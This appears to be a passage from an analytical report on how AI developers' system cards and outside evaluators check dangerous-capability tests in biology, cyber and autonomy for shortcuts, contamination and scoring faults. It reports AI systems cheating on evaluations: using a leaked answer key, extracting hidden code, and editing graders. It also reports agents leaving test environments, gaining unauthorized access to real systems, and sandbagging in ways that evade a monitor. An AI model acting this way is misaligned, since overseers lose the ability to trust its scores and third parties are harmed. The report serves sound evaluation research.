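OpenAI ran VCT in a single-answer format, in which the model picks one correct option. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so a reader of the report would have concluded that o3 was no better at troubleshooting virology experiments.

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed the test, later tested both models in its recommended format, in which a model gets credit only if it identifies every correct option. o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, which is nine points, or about a quarter, higher.

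The second format is much harder to get right by guessing. On an item with five statements, someone who guesses a single answer is right one time in five, while someone who marks each statement true or false at random gets the full set right one time in 32. The model must also judge every statement, so it can't pick the best-looking one and ignore the rest.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer version may have saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. This is plausible but unproven. Saturation at 59% would mean that the other 41% of the items were faulty or too hard for both models, and nobody has published the item-by-item results that would show this. The two comparisons also differ in more than format, because OpenAI used an early variant of VCT with slightly different questions and a different organisation ran the later test. SecureBio published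 its recommended format only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

The format also affects comparisons with people. Human experts averaged 22.1% on VCT in the harder format. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had no expert scores, so Reed and colleagues added them to its chart and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. But for VCT they had to compare the experts' scores in the harder format with the model's score in the easier one. They disclose this mismatch in a caption, but the VCT bar still can't show whether the model or the experts did better. o1's 35% and o3's 44% can be compared with the experts' average, and both are well above it.

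Changing the answer format is an alternative-condition test, and a very informative one here. For an ablation baseline, a tester could instead remove the question or the image, since VCT is multimodal. On WMDP-Bio, models got about half the items right without seeing the questions. The equivalent figure for VCT would help readers judge whether the 59% score came from knowledge of virology or from cues in the answer options.

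### The tests behind Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 judgments

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 (known weapons) but not CB-2 (new ones). Its case that the model had not reached CB-2 rested on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. The Mythos 5.1 card, published three weeks earlier, describes the weaknesses Anthropic considered disqualifying and the tests that exposed them.

The table below codes seven tests in the Mythos 5.1 card on the five checks. The first three tests concern the CB-1 threshold, the next two concern CB-2, and the last two concern both. The codes apply only to this card, because OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI run their own tests and may report different checks.

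| Test | (a) Ablation baseline | (b) Contamination or leak check | (c) Scoring audit | (d) Alternative-condition test | (e) Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, two tasks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Said to be done, no result | Not mentioned |
| VCT | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Result reported | Result reported |
| DNA screening evasion | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Result reported | Said to be done, no result | Not mentioned |
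| RNA sequence design | Not mentioned | Result reported | Not mentioned | Result reported | Result reported |
| Virus-shell (AAV) prediction | Not mentioned | Result reported | Not mentioned | Result reported | Not mentioned |
| Expert red-teaming | Not mentioned | Not applicable | Not mentioned | Result reported | Not mentioned |
| Tabletop exercise | Not mentioned | Not applicable | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Result reported |

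The first column has the same entry in every row, but Anthropic may still have run an ablation baseline. The company says it described the three CB-1 tests in detail in earlier cards, so those cards may report some of the missing checks. Some of the reported results also give less information than the codes suggest.

The CB-1 tests include long-form virology tasks, in which a model works through the design of a complex process for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic counts an end-to-end score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other. A small scoring error could have put the 0.81 above the threshold, and the card contains no audit that would rule this out.

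On VCT the model scored 0.58, far above the expert average of 0.221. That average is the test's positive control, but it is an odd one because experts get most of the items wrong. The card describes VCT as a multiple-choice test but does not repeat which answer format Anthropic used. Reed and colleagues list the Opus 4 report as using the harder format, and if Anthropic kept it, the comparison with experts is fair.

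Anthropic had also updated its software for running VCT and published old and new scores for two earlier models. Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55, and Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. The company considers the two versions equivalent for judging CB-1, and both models score far above the experts on either version. But the update reversed the order of the two models, so readers can't conclude anything from the gap between Mythos 5.1 and either of them on this test.

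In the third test, a model designs DNA fragments that would get past the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order and still assemble into a pathogenic virus. An automatic grader applies five criteria to designs for ten pathogens. To reach even the "low concern" level, a model must meet all five criteria for all ten pathogens with at least one method. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen.

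Anthropic warns that with its grader, "some potentially valid approaches may be excluded" and some designs that would not produce a working virus may pass. The table lists this as a reported result because it is a specific finding, although Anthropic gives no error rate. Anthropic says it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work in reality, and it intends to drop the test.

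A low score like this one needs a positive control. The card doesn't mention a reference design, or a design by a human expert, that meets all five criteria for all ten pathogens. The model's single success shows that passing is possible for one of them. For the other nine, a reader can't tell whether the model's designs fell short or the grader would have failed any design.

Anthropic concluded from these results and its other evidence that Mythos 5.1 may have reached CB-1, and applied the corresponding safeguards. So a shortcut in the long-form tasks or VCT would, if anything, have made the company too cautious.

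Anthropic ran both automated CB-2 tests with Dyno Therapeutics, which supplied unpublished data. In the RNA test, a model receives RNA sequences with scores from an unknown experiment. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score as high as possible. Predictions are graded by Spearman correlation, which measures how well the predicted order matches the true order.

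The RNA test has the best positive control in the card. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. On average, Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of these participants on design and the 90th on prediction. The comparison is imperfect because Dyno has been collecting the human results since 2018, so some participants may have had older tools.

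Anthropic also reran the RNA test after giving each model eight reports on another Claude model's earlier attempts, including their scores. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, which the company took as a sign that the model is better than its predecessor at learning from past attempts. But Anthropic also raised the time limit from two hours to 24 and the token allowance (roughly, how much text the model can process and write) from one million to two million, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. A third run with the higher limits but no reports would separate the two effects.

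In the AAV test, the model is given 1,000 modified versions of the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and estimates how likely each one is to assemble properly. The score is AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen faulty one, so random guessing scores about 0.5. Anthropic compared five set-ups. In one, the model had only its own reasoning and standard software. In another, it also had ESM-2, an existing AI model trained on protein sequences. In the other three, it could train its own protein model on one of three collections of public data.

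The reasoning-only set-up is the closest thing in the card to an ablation baseline, since it removes resources and Anthropic publishes the scores side by side. But the model still has the information that the prediction depends on. Anthropic treats reasoning-only as the main condition and considers a model notable if it beats a simple application of ESM-2 there, which Mythos 5.1 did. The ESM-2 score serves as a threshold and doesn't show that a fully capable system would score highly, and Anthropic had no human results for this test.

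Proper ablation baselines for these two tests would take little work. For the RNA test, a tester could shuffle the scores attached to the training sequences so that they carried no information about which sequences work. A model that still predicted the correct order would be relying on general regularities in RNA or on something it had seen before. For the AAV test, the tester could withhold the original shell sequence and the name of the virus, and give only the short inserted pieces. If the AUROC hardly changed, the model would be scoring the pieces by simple properties, without using information about the shell they have to fit into.

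Anthropic says it has "high confidence" that both tests measure skill "without contamination from training data", because the test data are unpublished. This is a good argument, and for the AAV test the company also cut off internet access. However, the argument rests on the design of the tests rather than on a search for contamination. Anthropic used both tests on earlier models, and the card doesn't mention whether the company kept records of those runs out of later training.

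Mythos 5.1 passed at least one benchmark of notable capability on each automated CB-2 test. Anthropic still placed it below CB-2, mainly because of what people found when they worked with the model. The company calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for such a decision.

It lists four disqualifying weaknesses. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it went along with weak plans. It sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of papers that it cited correctly. It also gave estimates without stating their uncertainty and proposed impractical laboratory plans. These are plausible reasons to doubt that a model can replace a rare specialist. But they are judgments by small groups of people, so the reader needs to know whether those people and their rating scales would have identified a model that could replace one.

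Experts in the red-teaming exercise rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 3 meant it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 meant its insights were comparable to a world-leading expert's. Biology experts gave a median of 2. In chemistry, two experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

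CB-2 is about replacing world-leading specialists, so the absence of any 4s is important evidence. A positive control would show how strong that evidence is. Anthropic could give the panel advice written by a world-leading specialist, present it as the model's, and see whether the panel rated it a 4. If the panel gave it a 2 or 3, the model's own ratings would be much weaker evidence that the model falls short of CB-2.

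The tabletop exercise came closer to having such a control. Five teams, each pairing a PhD-level biologist with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

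Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists with the model had largely overcome the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agreed. This interpretation points towards the CB-2 threshold, though a plant-disease specialist is not necessarily one of the few world-leading experts its definition refers to. But the result would have been the same if the graders couldn't recognise expertise, and with five teams it could also have been due to chance.

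An ablation baseline could help decide between these readings. If specialist and generalist teams did the same exercise without the model and the graders could tell the two groups apart, the model probably closed the gap. If the graders still couldn't, the exercise can't detect the gap. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, which suggests that teams without it would need more time but doesn't show whether specialists or generalists would do better.

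In the later exercise with Mythos 5.2, the highest-rated report came from a team of bacteriophage experts, according to the system card passage that Mowshowitz quotes. This is weak evidence that the graders could recognise expertise. Mowshowitz is not convinced that the method would give advance warning of a model that overcomes the familiar weaknesses.

### Results with and without safeguards

Refusals can lower scores on biological tests too. McCaslin and colleagues, citing Bowen and colleagues (2025), warn against reporting results only for models with safeguards. If users later find a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards, the released model would be more dangerous than its scores suggested. Readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects limited ability, poor elicitation or safeguards that testers didn't try hard enough to defeat.

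For the red-teaming and several of the CB-1 scores, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. It ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final version. This split is reasonable because refusals had lowered scores on the first group of tests. But showing the effect of the safeguards requires scores from both versions on the same test, and Anthropic gives only one score per task. It also doesn't specify which CB-1 scores came from which version. Earlier in the card, it states that all the evaluations in the section used the final version, which contradicts its later description.

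The helpful-only version also refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions, but gives no refusal rate. A rate would have been easy to publish and would have let readers estimate how much higher the scores could have been.

A more awkward problem with the red-teaming is that participants may have judged a version that was worse than the released model in the respects that mattered for the decision. Anthropic says it suspects that the weaknesses it considered disqualifying for CB-2 were somewhat more pronounced in the helpful-only version. It has modestly lowered its confidence as a result, but says that similar weaknesses are easy to observe in the final model. It also says that better prompting and software reduced the weaknesses but did not remove the gaps in ideas and knowledge.

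The table counts an alternative-condition result for red-teaming because of these observations, which are relevant but come without ratings. Anthropic could have shown how far the two versions differed by having a few of the same experts rate the final model on harmless scientific problems of similar difficulty, which it would have had no reason to refuse.

### Tests that have no answer options

Some newer biological tests use tasks instead of questions. ABC-Bench is a set of biosecurity-relevant tasks that a model carries out on a computer. In ABLE, which complements it, a model designs a protein with specialised biological AI tools, using a workflow that could serve both beneficial and harmful purposes.

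SecureBio tested a pre-release model with the developer's biological content filter switched off, and found that the model's ranking depended on the type of test. On question-based tests of expert knowledge, the model was the best or among the few best, and it beat every human expert score. On task-based tests, it did well on ABC-Bench but did not surpass other leading models, and it matched them on ABLE after a correction to the results. SecureBio considered the evidence from the task-based tests less conclusive.

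A model can know more than other models without being better at using what it knows, so a gap of this kind doesn't prove that the knowledge scores were inflated. Still, developers who rely on question-based tests have reason to add tasks like these, particularly once models score above every expert and the questions no longer separate one model from another.

A model can't use the choices-only shortcut on tasks without answer options, but it can use others. It might find the expected output in a file that the tester left accessible, satisfy an automatic grader with a design that wouldn't work, or rely mostly on a specialised tool. To check for reliance on a tool, the tester can run the tool alone with default settings and publish its score beside the model's, much as Anthropic did with ESM-2. To check for the other two shortcuts, the tester can withhold the input data that a task depends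 on and see whether the model still passes.

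## Do system cards report these checks for cyber and autonomy tests?

Most cyber and autonomy tests give a model a computer and a goal. The model works as an agent, writing commands, reading the output and trying again until it submits an answer or runs out of time. To check for shortcuts, a tester removes parts of the agent's environment and reads the record of what the agent did.

### Checking one hacking task

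Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. In one invented example, a bakery's ordering website runs on a closed test network. The agent gets the site's address and source code, and has to find a flaw that lets it read the flag from a file on the server. A scoring program records a pass if the agent's submission matches the flag.

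The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing and submits an empty answer, which should fail. If the flag didn't load when the tester set up the scoring program, the program compares every submission with an empty string. It then passes the do-nothing agent and fails an agent that broke into the site and submitted the real flag.

Real tests have similar faults. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a preprint that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for agents. In the preprint, agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks, which can happen when the right response to a customer's request is to leave the booking alone.

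The tester can also give a real agent the instructions but not the target's website or source code. If the agent still submits the right flag, it must have got it another way. It may have seen the task in training, guessed a flag like "sourdough", or found a copy in a backup folder the tester forgot to delete. This is the nearest equivalent of a choices-only test. But an agent that remembers a published walkthrough still needs the website to carry it out, so it wouldn't find the flag in this check but would pass the real task.

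The tester looks for walkthroughs by searching the web for the task's text and its flag. If someone published a solution before the model's training cutoff, the agent might know it even without internet access, though the search can't show that the agent used it. A second run with the internet switched off gives some evidence about whether the agent looked up a solution during the first. If the agent now fails, it may have been reading a solution online, or it may only have been downloading an ordinary tool.

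Transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, can settle questions like that. They can also show that the agent gave up on the website and edited the scoring program to always record a pass. A run without the target would reveal this only if the agent tried the same trick there.

In terms of the five checks, the do-nothing agent and the run without the target are ablation baselines. The web search and the offline run are checks for leaked answers, and reading transcripts for undeserved passes is a scoring audit. The bakery task also needs a positive control, because if the tester forgot to open the network port that leads to the flaw, every agent would fail and only a reference solution would show why.

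*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak of this kind in BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the style of the questions that it was probably taking BrowseComp, then found the answer key and used it.

Anthropic flagged 11 such unintended solutions, removed the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got eight right. BrowseComp isn't a gating test, but the rerun is a good example for tests that are, because it replaced doubtful passes with measured results. It also shows that an agent may cheat on a task it could have done honestly.

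After OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July 2026, apparently to learn how they were scored, Anthropic reviewed its own transcripts. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, describes three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorized access to real organisations' systems, which is a strong reason to read transcripts when the evaluations are first run.

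### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of cheating

The best example of a disclosed check comes from METR (2026), an outside research organisation that tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR reports a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it estimates a model can complete half the time. It calculates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on software tasks of different lengths.

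METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
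|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. If METR had published only the first row, readers would have seen an ordinary-looking estimate and interval.

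Each treatment depends on an assumption about what the model could have done without cheating. Counting a cheat as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task, and the BrowseComp rerun shows how wrong that can be. Counting it as a success gives the same credit for finding the answer as for doing the work. Discarding the runs avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several long tasks especially informative about the time horizon.

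For a rule-out claim, the standard method is the least cautious of the three because it produces the lowest estimate of capability. METR did not rely on it. Instead, METR used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR therefore did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research. This is reasonable, but an argument from the trend would be least reliable for a model that had broken it.

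Fixing the faults that the model exploited and rerunning the tasks would give a firmer answer. METR also notes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might reduce cheating. Either remedy takes work, and a capable model may find another fault on the second run.

### Errors that make a model look less able

Undeserved failures get less attention than undeserved passes but are just as serious for a safety test, because they may lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

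SWE-bench Verified contains both kinds of error. It is a set of 500 real software problems for which a model writes fixes and hidden tests check whether they work. Developers have used it to help assess autonomy. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems chosen because models often failed them. Of these, at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, which would raise their scores.

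The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI checked, which it chose because it expected trouble there. It comes to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. In July 2026, OpenAI judged that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, were broken, or roughly 220 tasks. Calling a task "broken" doesn't show whether scores are too low or too high, because its test may be too strict or too lenient.

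Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks without having seen the answers, but overly strict tests reject 12 of its correct fixes. If it remembers the answers to 12 other tasks, it still scores 60. The total is right, but nobody could use it to predict how the model would do on new problems with sound tests. Strict tests may even favour memory over skill, because a model that remembers the original programmer's fix will pass a test that wrongly rejects every other correct fix.

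Caban's paper roughly models how such faults combine by multiplying the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the scoring, so losses of 30%, 20% and 25% leave 42% of the valid signal. Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem. It is a useful warning against treating each fault as minor, but it doesn't show whether the final score is too high or too low.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two more examples of faulty tests. OpenAI stopped using OPQA, one of its measures of AI research skill, partly because a review found that some problems were unsolvable under the test conditions. It also replaced the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding security flaws in web browsers' JavaScript engines, because the grader couldn't reliably trace an attack to the flaw it exploited.

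A model could also lower its own score by sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on questions from WMDP, the family of tests that includes WMDP-Bio, Astra's score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a software engineering test, the monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate failures.

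OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. The experiment weakens any argument that a low score must reflect the model's real ability because its reasoning looked normal, and an ablation baseline would not strengthen that argument. The experiment doesn't show that Astra sandbags without being instructed to.

### The evidence for Astra's Critical cyber level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework places a model at its Critical level in cybersecurity if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal.

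In August 2026, OpenAI said that its preliminary results for Astra were too strong to rule out the Critical level. By the release on 3 September, it had decided that the model met that threshold, and it initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers. A shortcut that inflated these test scores would therefore have made OpenAI too cautious, as with Anthropic's CB-1 tests.

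One of the tests, ExploitBench, covers 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the agent receives the vulnerable code, a short description and the fix, and must build an attack. It earns partial credit for each of 16 capabilities it demonstrates, and full credit if it can run arbitrary code. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

OpenAI warned that this score may be inflated because the flaws were already public. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that to get in. The model showed skill at attacking the software without demonstrating the specific skill the task was meant to measure.

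OpenAI then built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws. Testing on newer flaws is a very good way to address contamination, but it doesn't show how much memory contributed to the original 100%, since the newer flaws may be easier or harder. To measure that, a tester could give Astra only the catalogue number of each old flaw, with no code, description or fix, and count how many attacks it could still outline.

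The warning about old flaws also matters for Anthropic. The company lists ExploitBench among the tests on which Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5, and says that Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its card. Anthropic sees no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities, but high scores on known flaws can't establish or refute that conclusion. A retest on flaws disclosed after the model's cutoff would be more informative.

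The table codes the cyber tests in OpenAI's assessment of Astra's capabilities. The codes are based on the card's written text, so they may miss results shown only in charts, particularly those for different levels of reasoning effort.

| Test | (a) Ablation baseline | (b) Contamination or leak check | (c) Scoring audit | (d) Alternative-condition test | (e) Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
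| ExploitBench, both versions | Not mentioned | Result reported | Not mentioned | Result reported | Not mentioned |
| SEC-bench Pro | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Result reported | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| ExploitGym | Not mentioned | Said to be done, no result | Said to be done, no result | Result reported | Not mentioned |
| SRE-Bench | Not mentioned | Said to be done, no result | Not mentioned | Result reported | Not mentioned |
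| Sandbox Bench | Not mentioned | Result reported | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Expert-led attacks on real software | Not mentioned | Result reported | Result reported | Result reported | Not applicable |

The table does not cover Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, Muse Spark 1.3, Grok 4.7 or Beam, so these codes don't show what developers disclose about them. OpenAI may have run checks on Astra that it left out of the card.

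ExploitGym has the most careful scoring. It contains 869 known flaws, and an agent passes only if it retrieves a flag that the test generates anew for each run and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. The test also runs offline, partly to reduce cheating. But OpenAI does not report how many passes the judge rejected. Publishing the score with and without those rejections would show how much shortcuts could have added, much as METR's three estimates do.

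An AI judge needs checking as well. In a non-random sample of 55 papers on evaluating agents, Caban found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. Caban proposes an agreement of at least 0.80 for scoring that decides whether a model is released, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A developer could measure this agreement by having people grade a sample of the transcripts that the AI judge scored.

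In SRE-Bench, an agent must work out what compiled programs do without seeing their source code. The programs were written privately to prevent contamination, and Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts. A positive control would add little, because this score already shows that nearly all the tasks are solvable.

Sandbox Bench has 22 capture-the-flag tasks, all but one built on flaws that were not yet public. It is listed in the table as a contamination result because there was no published solution that Astra could have memorized. Astra solved 10 of the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

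The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, but no hints. After 29 hours, it had built a working attack on a web browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained higher privileges on a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

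The browser result shows what a scoring audit can do. The first pass was real but overstated what Astra had achieved, and the retest corrected that. An ablation baseline would have added little, because a working attack through a previously unknown flaw in current software shows the capability regardless of what the agent remembered or looked up.

Two targets are not "many" systems, though the browser attack may meet OpenAI's second condition. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, found more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 tasks in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest tasks. Those seven failures would be stronger evidence of the models' limits if a human expert had solved the same tasks. OpenAI's decision to treat Astra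 as Critical looks like a cautious reading of this evidence, and it is better to err on the side of caution.

### The evidence against rapid self-improvement

For AI self-improvement, by contrast, OpenAI judged that Astra was below the High threshold, the lower of its two levels. Five tests informed this judgment. Because it rules out High capability, the errors to worry about are those that lower scores. OpenAI later placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High.

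| Test | (a) Ablation baseline | (b) Contamination or leak check | (c) Scoring audit | (d) Alternative-condition test | (e) Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Result reported |
| KernelGen 1P | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Said to be done, no result | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| NanoGPT | Result reported (zero by formula) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Result reported |
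| PostTrainBench Lite | Result reported (zero by formula) | Said to be done, no result | Said to be done, no result | Not mentioned | Result reported |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Result reported |

Two of the tests have a do-nothing baseline in their scoring formula. In PostTrainBench Lite, an agent has five hours to improve a small language model's score on a benchmark. Its reward is

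(*S*<sub>trial</sub> − *S*<sub>base</sub>)/(*S*<sub>instruct</sub> − *S*<sub>base</sub>),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here *S*<sub>trial</sub> is the score of the model the agent submits, *S*<sub>base</sub> is the score of the model it started with, and *S*<sub>instruct</sub> is the score of a finished reference version. If the original model scores 20%, the reference 60% and the agent's version 44%, the reward is 0.6. An agent that submits the original model unchanged gets zero.

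The reference model in the formula also serves as a positive control, because its score shows that a better result is possible. But its makers may have had far more than five hours and one processor, so a low reward could reflect the agent's limited time and hardware as much as its skill.

An AI judge looks for invalid strategies, such as training on the benchmark's own test questions, and gives those runs a reward of zero. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same treatment. Scoring these runs as zero makes sense for comparing honest performance, but it also makes it easier to rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI could publish the share of zeros that came from the judge, or rerun those attempts without access to the test questions.

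In NanoGPT, an agent must speed up the training of a small language model, and its score is the share of training time it saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which would cut an hour of training to less than 17 minutes. Doing nothing scores zero, but copying a known recipe might score very well. METR (2026) uses a related task, a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, which is a popular public competition. Where past entries are public, a tester should search for solutions the agent could have learned and compare the agent's code with them.

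The research debugging test, the closest to a developer's daily work, contains 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78.05%), which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold for High. The human fixes show that the bugs were solvable when they arose, but some may no longer be solvable with the files in the test, a fault OpenAI found in some OPQA problems. Running the original fixes in the test environment would show whether all 41 are still solvable. For an ablation baseline, a tester could give Astra only the researchers' description of each problem, without the code or logs, and count how many causes it guesses correctly.

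Anthropic makes a different kind of rule-out claim. It says that Opus 5.5 is still far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures don't show a sustained doubling of the pace of development that the company can attribute to AI.

Attributing a laboratory's speedup to AI is hard because the result depends heavily on an estimate of how fast work would have gone without the model. If a laboratory works twice as fast as it did a year ago with 50% more staff, and output grows in proportion to staff, the extra people account for a factor of 1.5 and AI for at most 2/1.5, or about 1.33. A larger computing budget would lower the AI share further. If the laboratory had instead lost staff, the same doubling would imply more than a twofold contribution from AI.

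That estimate serves as an ablation baseline. Anthropic could measure the quantity directly by randomly assigning similar research tasks to be done with or without Claude and comparing how long they take. Anthropic would lose some working time, and researchers who rely on Claude every day might be unusually slow without it, but the comparison would produce a number that others could examine.

Anthropic says that external testing was consistent with its conclusion. METR tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not aim to verify Anthropic's compliance with any particular threshold. Its findings support Anthropic's conclusion but do not confirm the company's measurement.

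Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 5, calling it "not close to substituting" for its researchers. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, objected that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes". His objection to the tests is fair, because a test that every recent model passes can't show that a new one is below a threshold. But the judgment of people who work with a model every day is still evidence, and it would be stronger if Anthropic said in advance what those people would expect to see from a model that had crossed the threshold.

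### How valid are studies of loss of control?

Autonomy tests are also relevant to the broader worry that developers could lose the ability to predict or steer an AI system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to such a loss of control. The properties include strategic deception, autonomous replication and reward hacking (earning a high score in ways the designers didn't intend).

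Three of the researchers independently rated each study on construct validity, how much of the property it covered, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They settled differences by majority vote. If a study received one rating of "insufficient", they treated its evidence as speculative, whatever it had found. If a study's ratings were mostly middling, they could judge the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of the result.

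Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Autonomous replication was rated speculative because the only two studies disagreed. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible. Stricter scoring changes that last rating to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

In situational awareness tests, a model may answer questions about itself correctly because it has memorized facts from its training data. As an ablation baseline, a tester could ask a different model with similar training data the same questions about the first model. If the second model did just as well, the questions would not require self-knowledge.

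Uuk and colleagues say that "weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it isn't direct evidence about Astra or Opus 5.5. METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol are newer evidence of reward hacking, and they came from an ordinary capability test that wasn't designed to provoke it.

Public benchmarks are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. For now, outsiders judging a developer's claims about these capabilities depend mostly on tests by the developer and the evaluators it invites.

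## What do outside evaluators check and disclose?

Developers invite outside evaluators from private organisations, such as SecureBio and METR, and from government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, says outside assessments can help confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement a developer's expertise. AISI has been more guarded, saying the science is too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

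Running a test independently doesn't remove its shortcuts. If a developer and an outside evaluator use the same multiple-choice test, and a model can pick the right answer to half the questions without seeing them, both will report the same inflated score. Their agreement is good evidence that the developer ran the test properly, but not that the test measures the capability.

### What evaluators' own standards ask for

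AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for showing that an outside assessment had enough independence, access and transparency. Its contributors include METR, SecureBio, the research organisation Epoch and a dozen universities, according to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026). In its published principles, SecureBio describes the standard under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. An evaluator could do well on all five even if models could answer many of its test questions through shortcuts, as long as it described the test openly.

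SecureBio adds several practices, mostly to guard against contamination. It keeps a "holdout" set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and regularly compares models' scores on that set with their scores on the other tasks. It also plants canary strings, which are distinctive, easily searched pieces of text, and checks whether tasks have leaked. Developers get summary scores without solutions, so they can't optimise a model for particular tasks.

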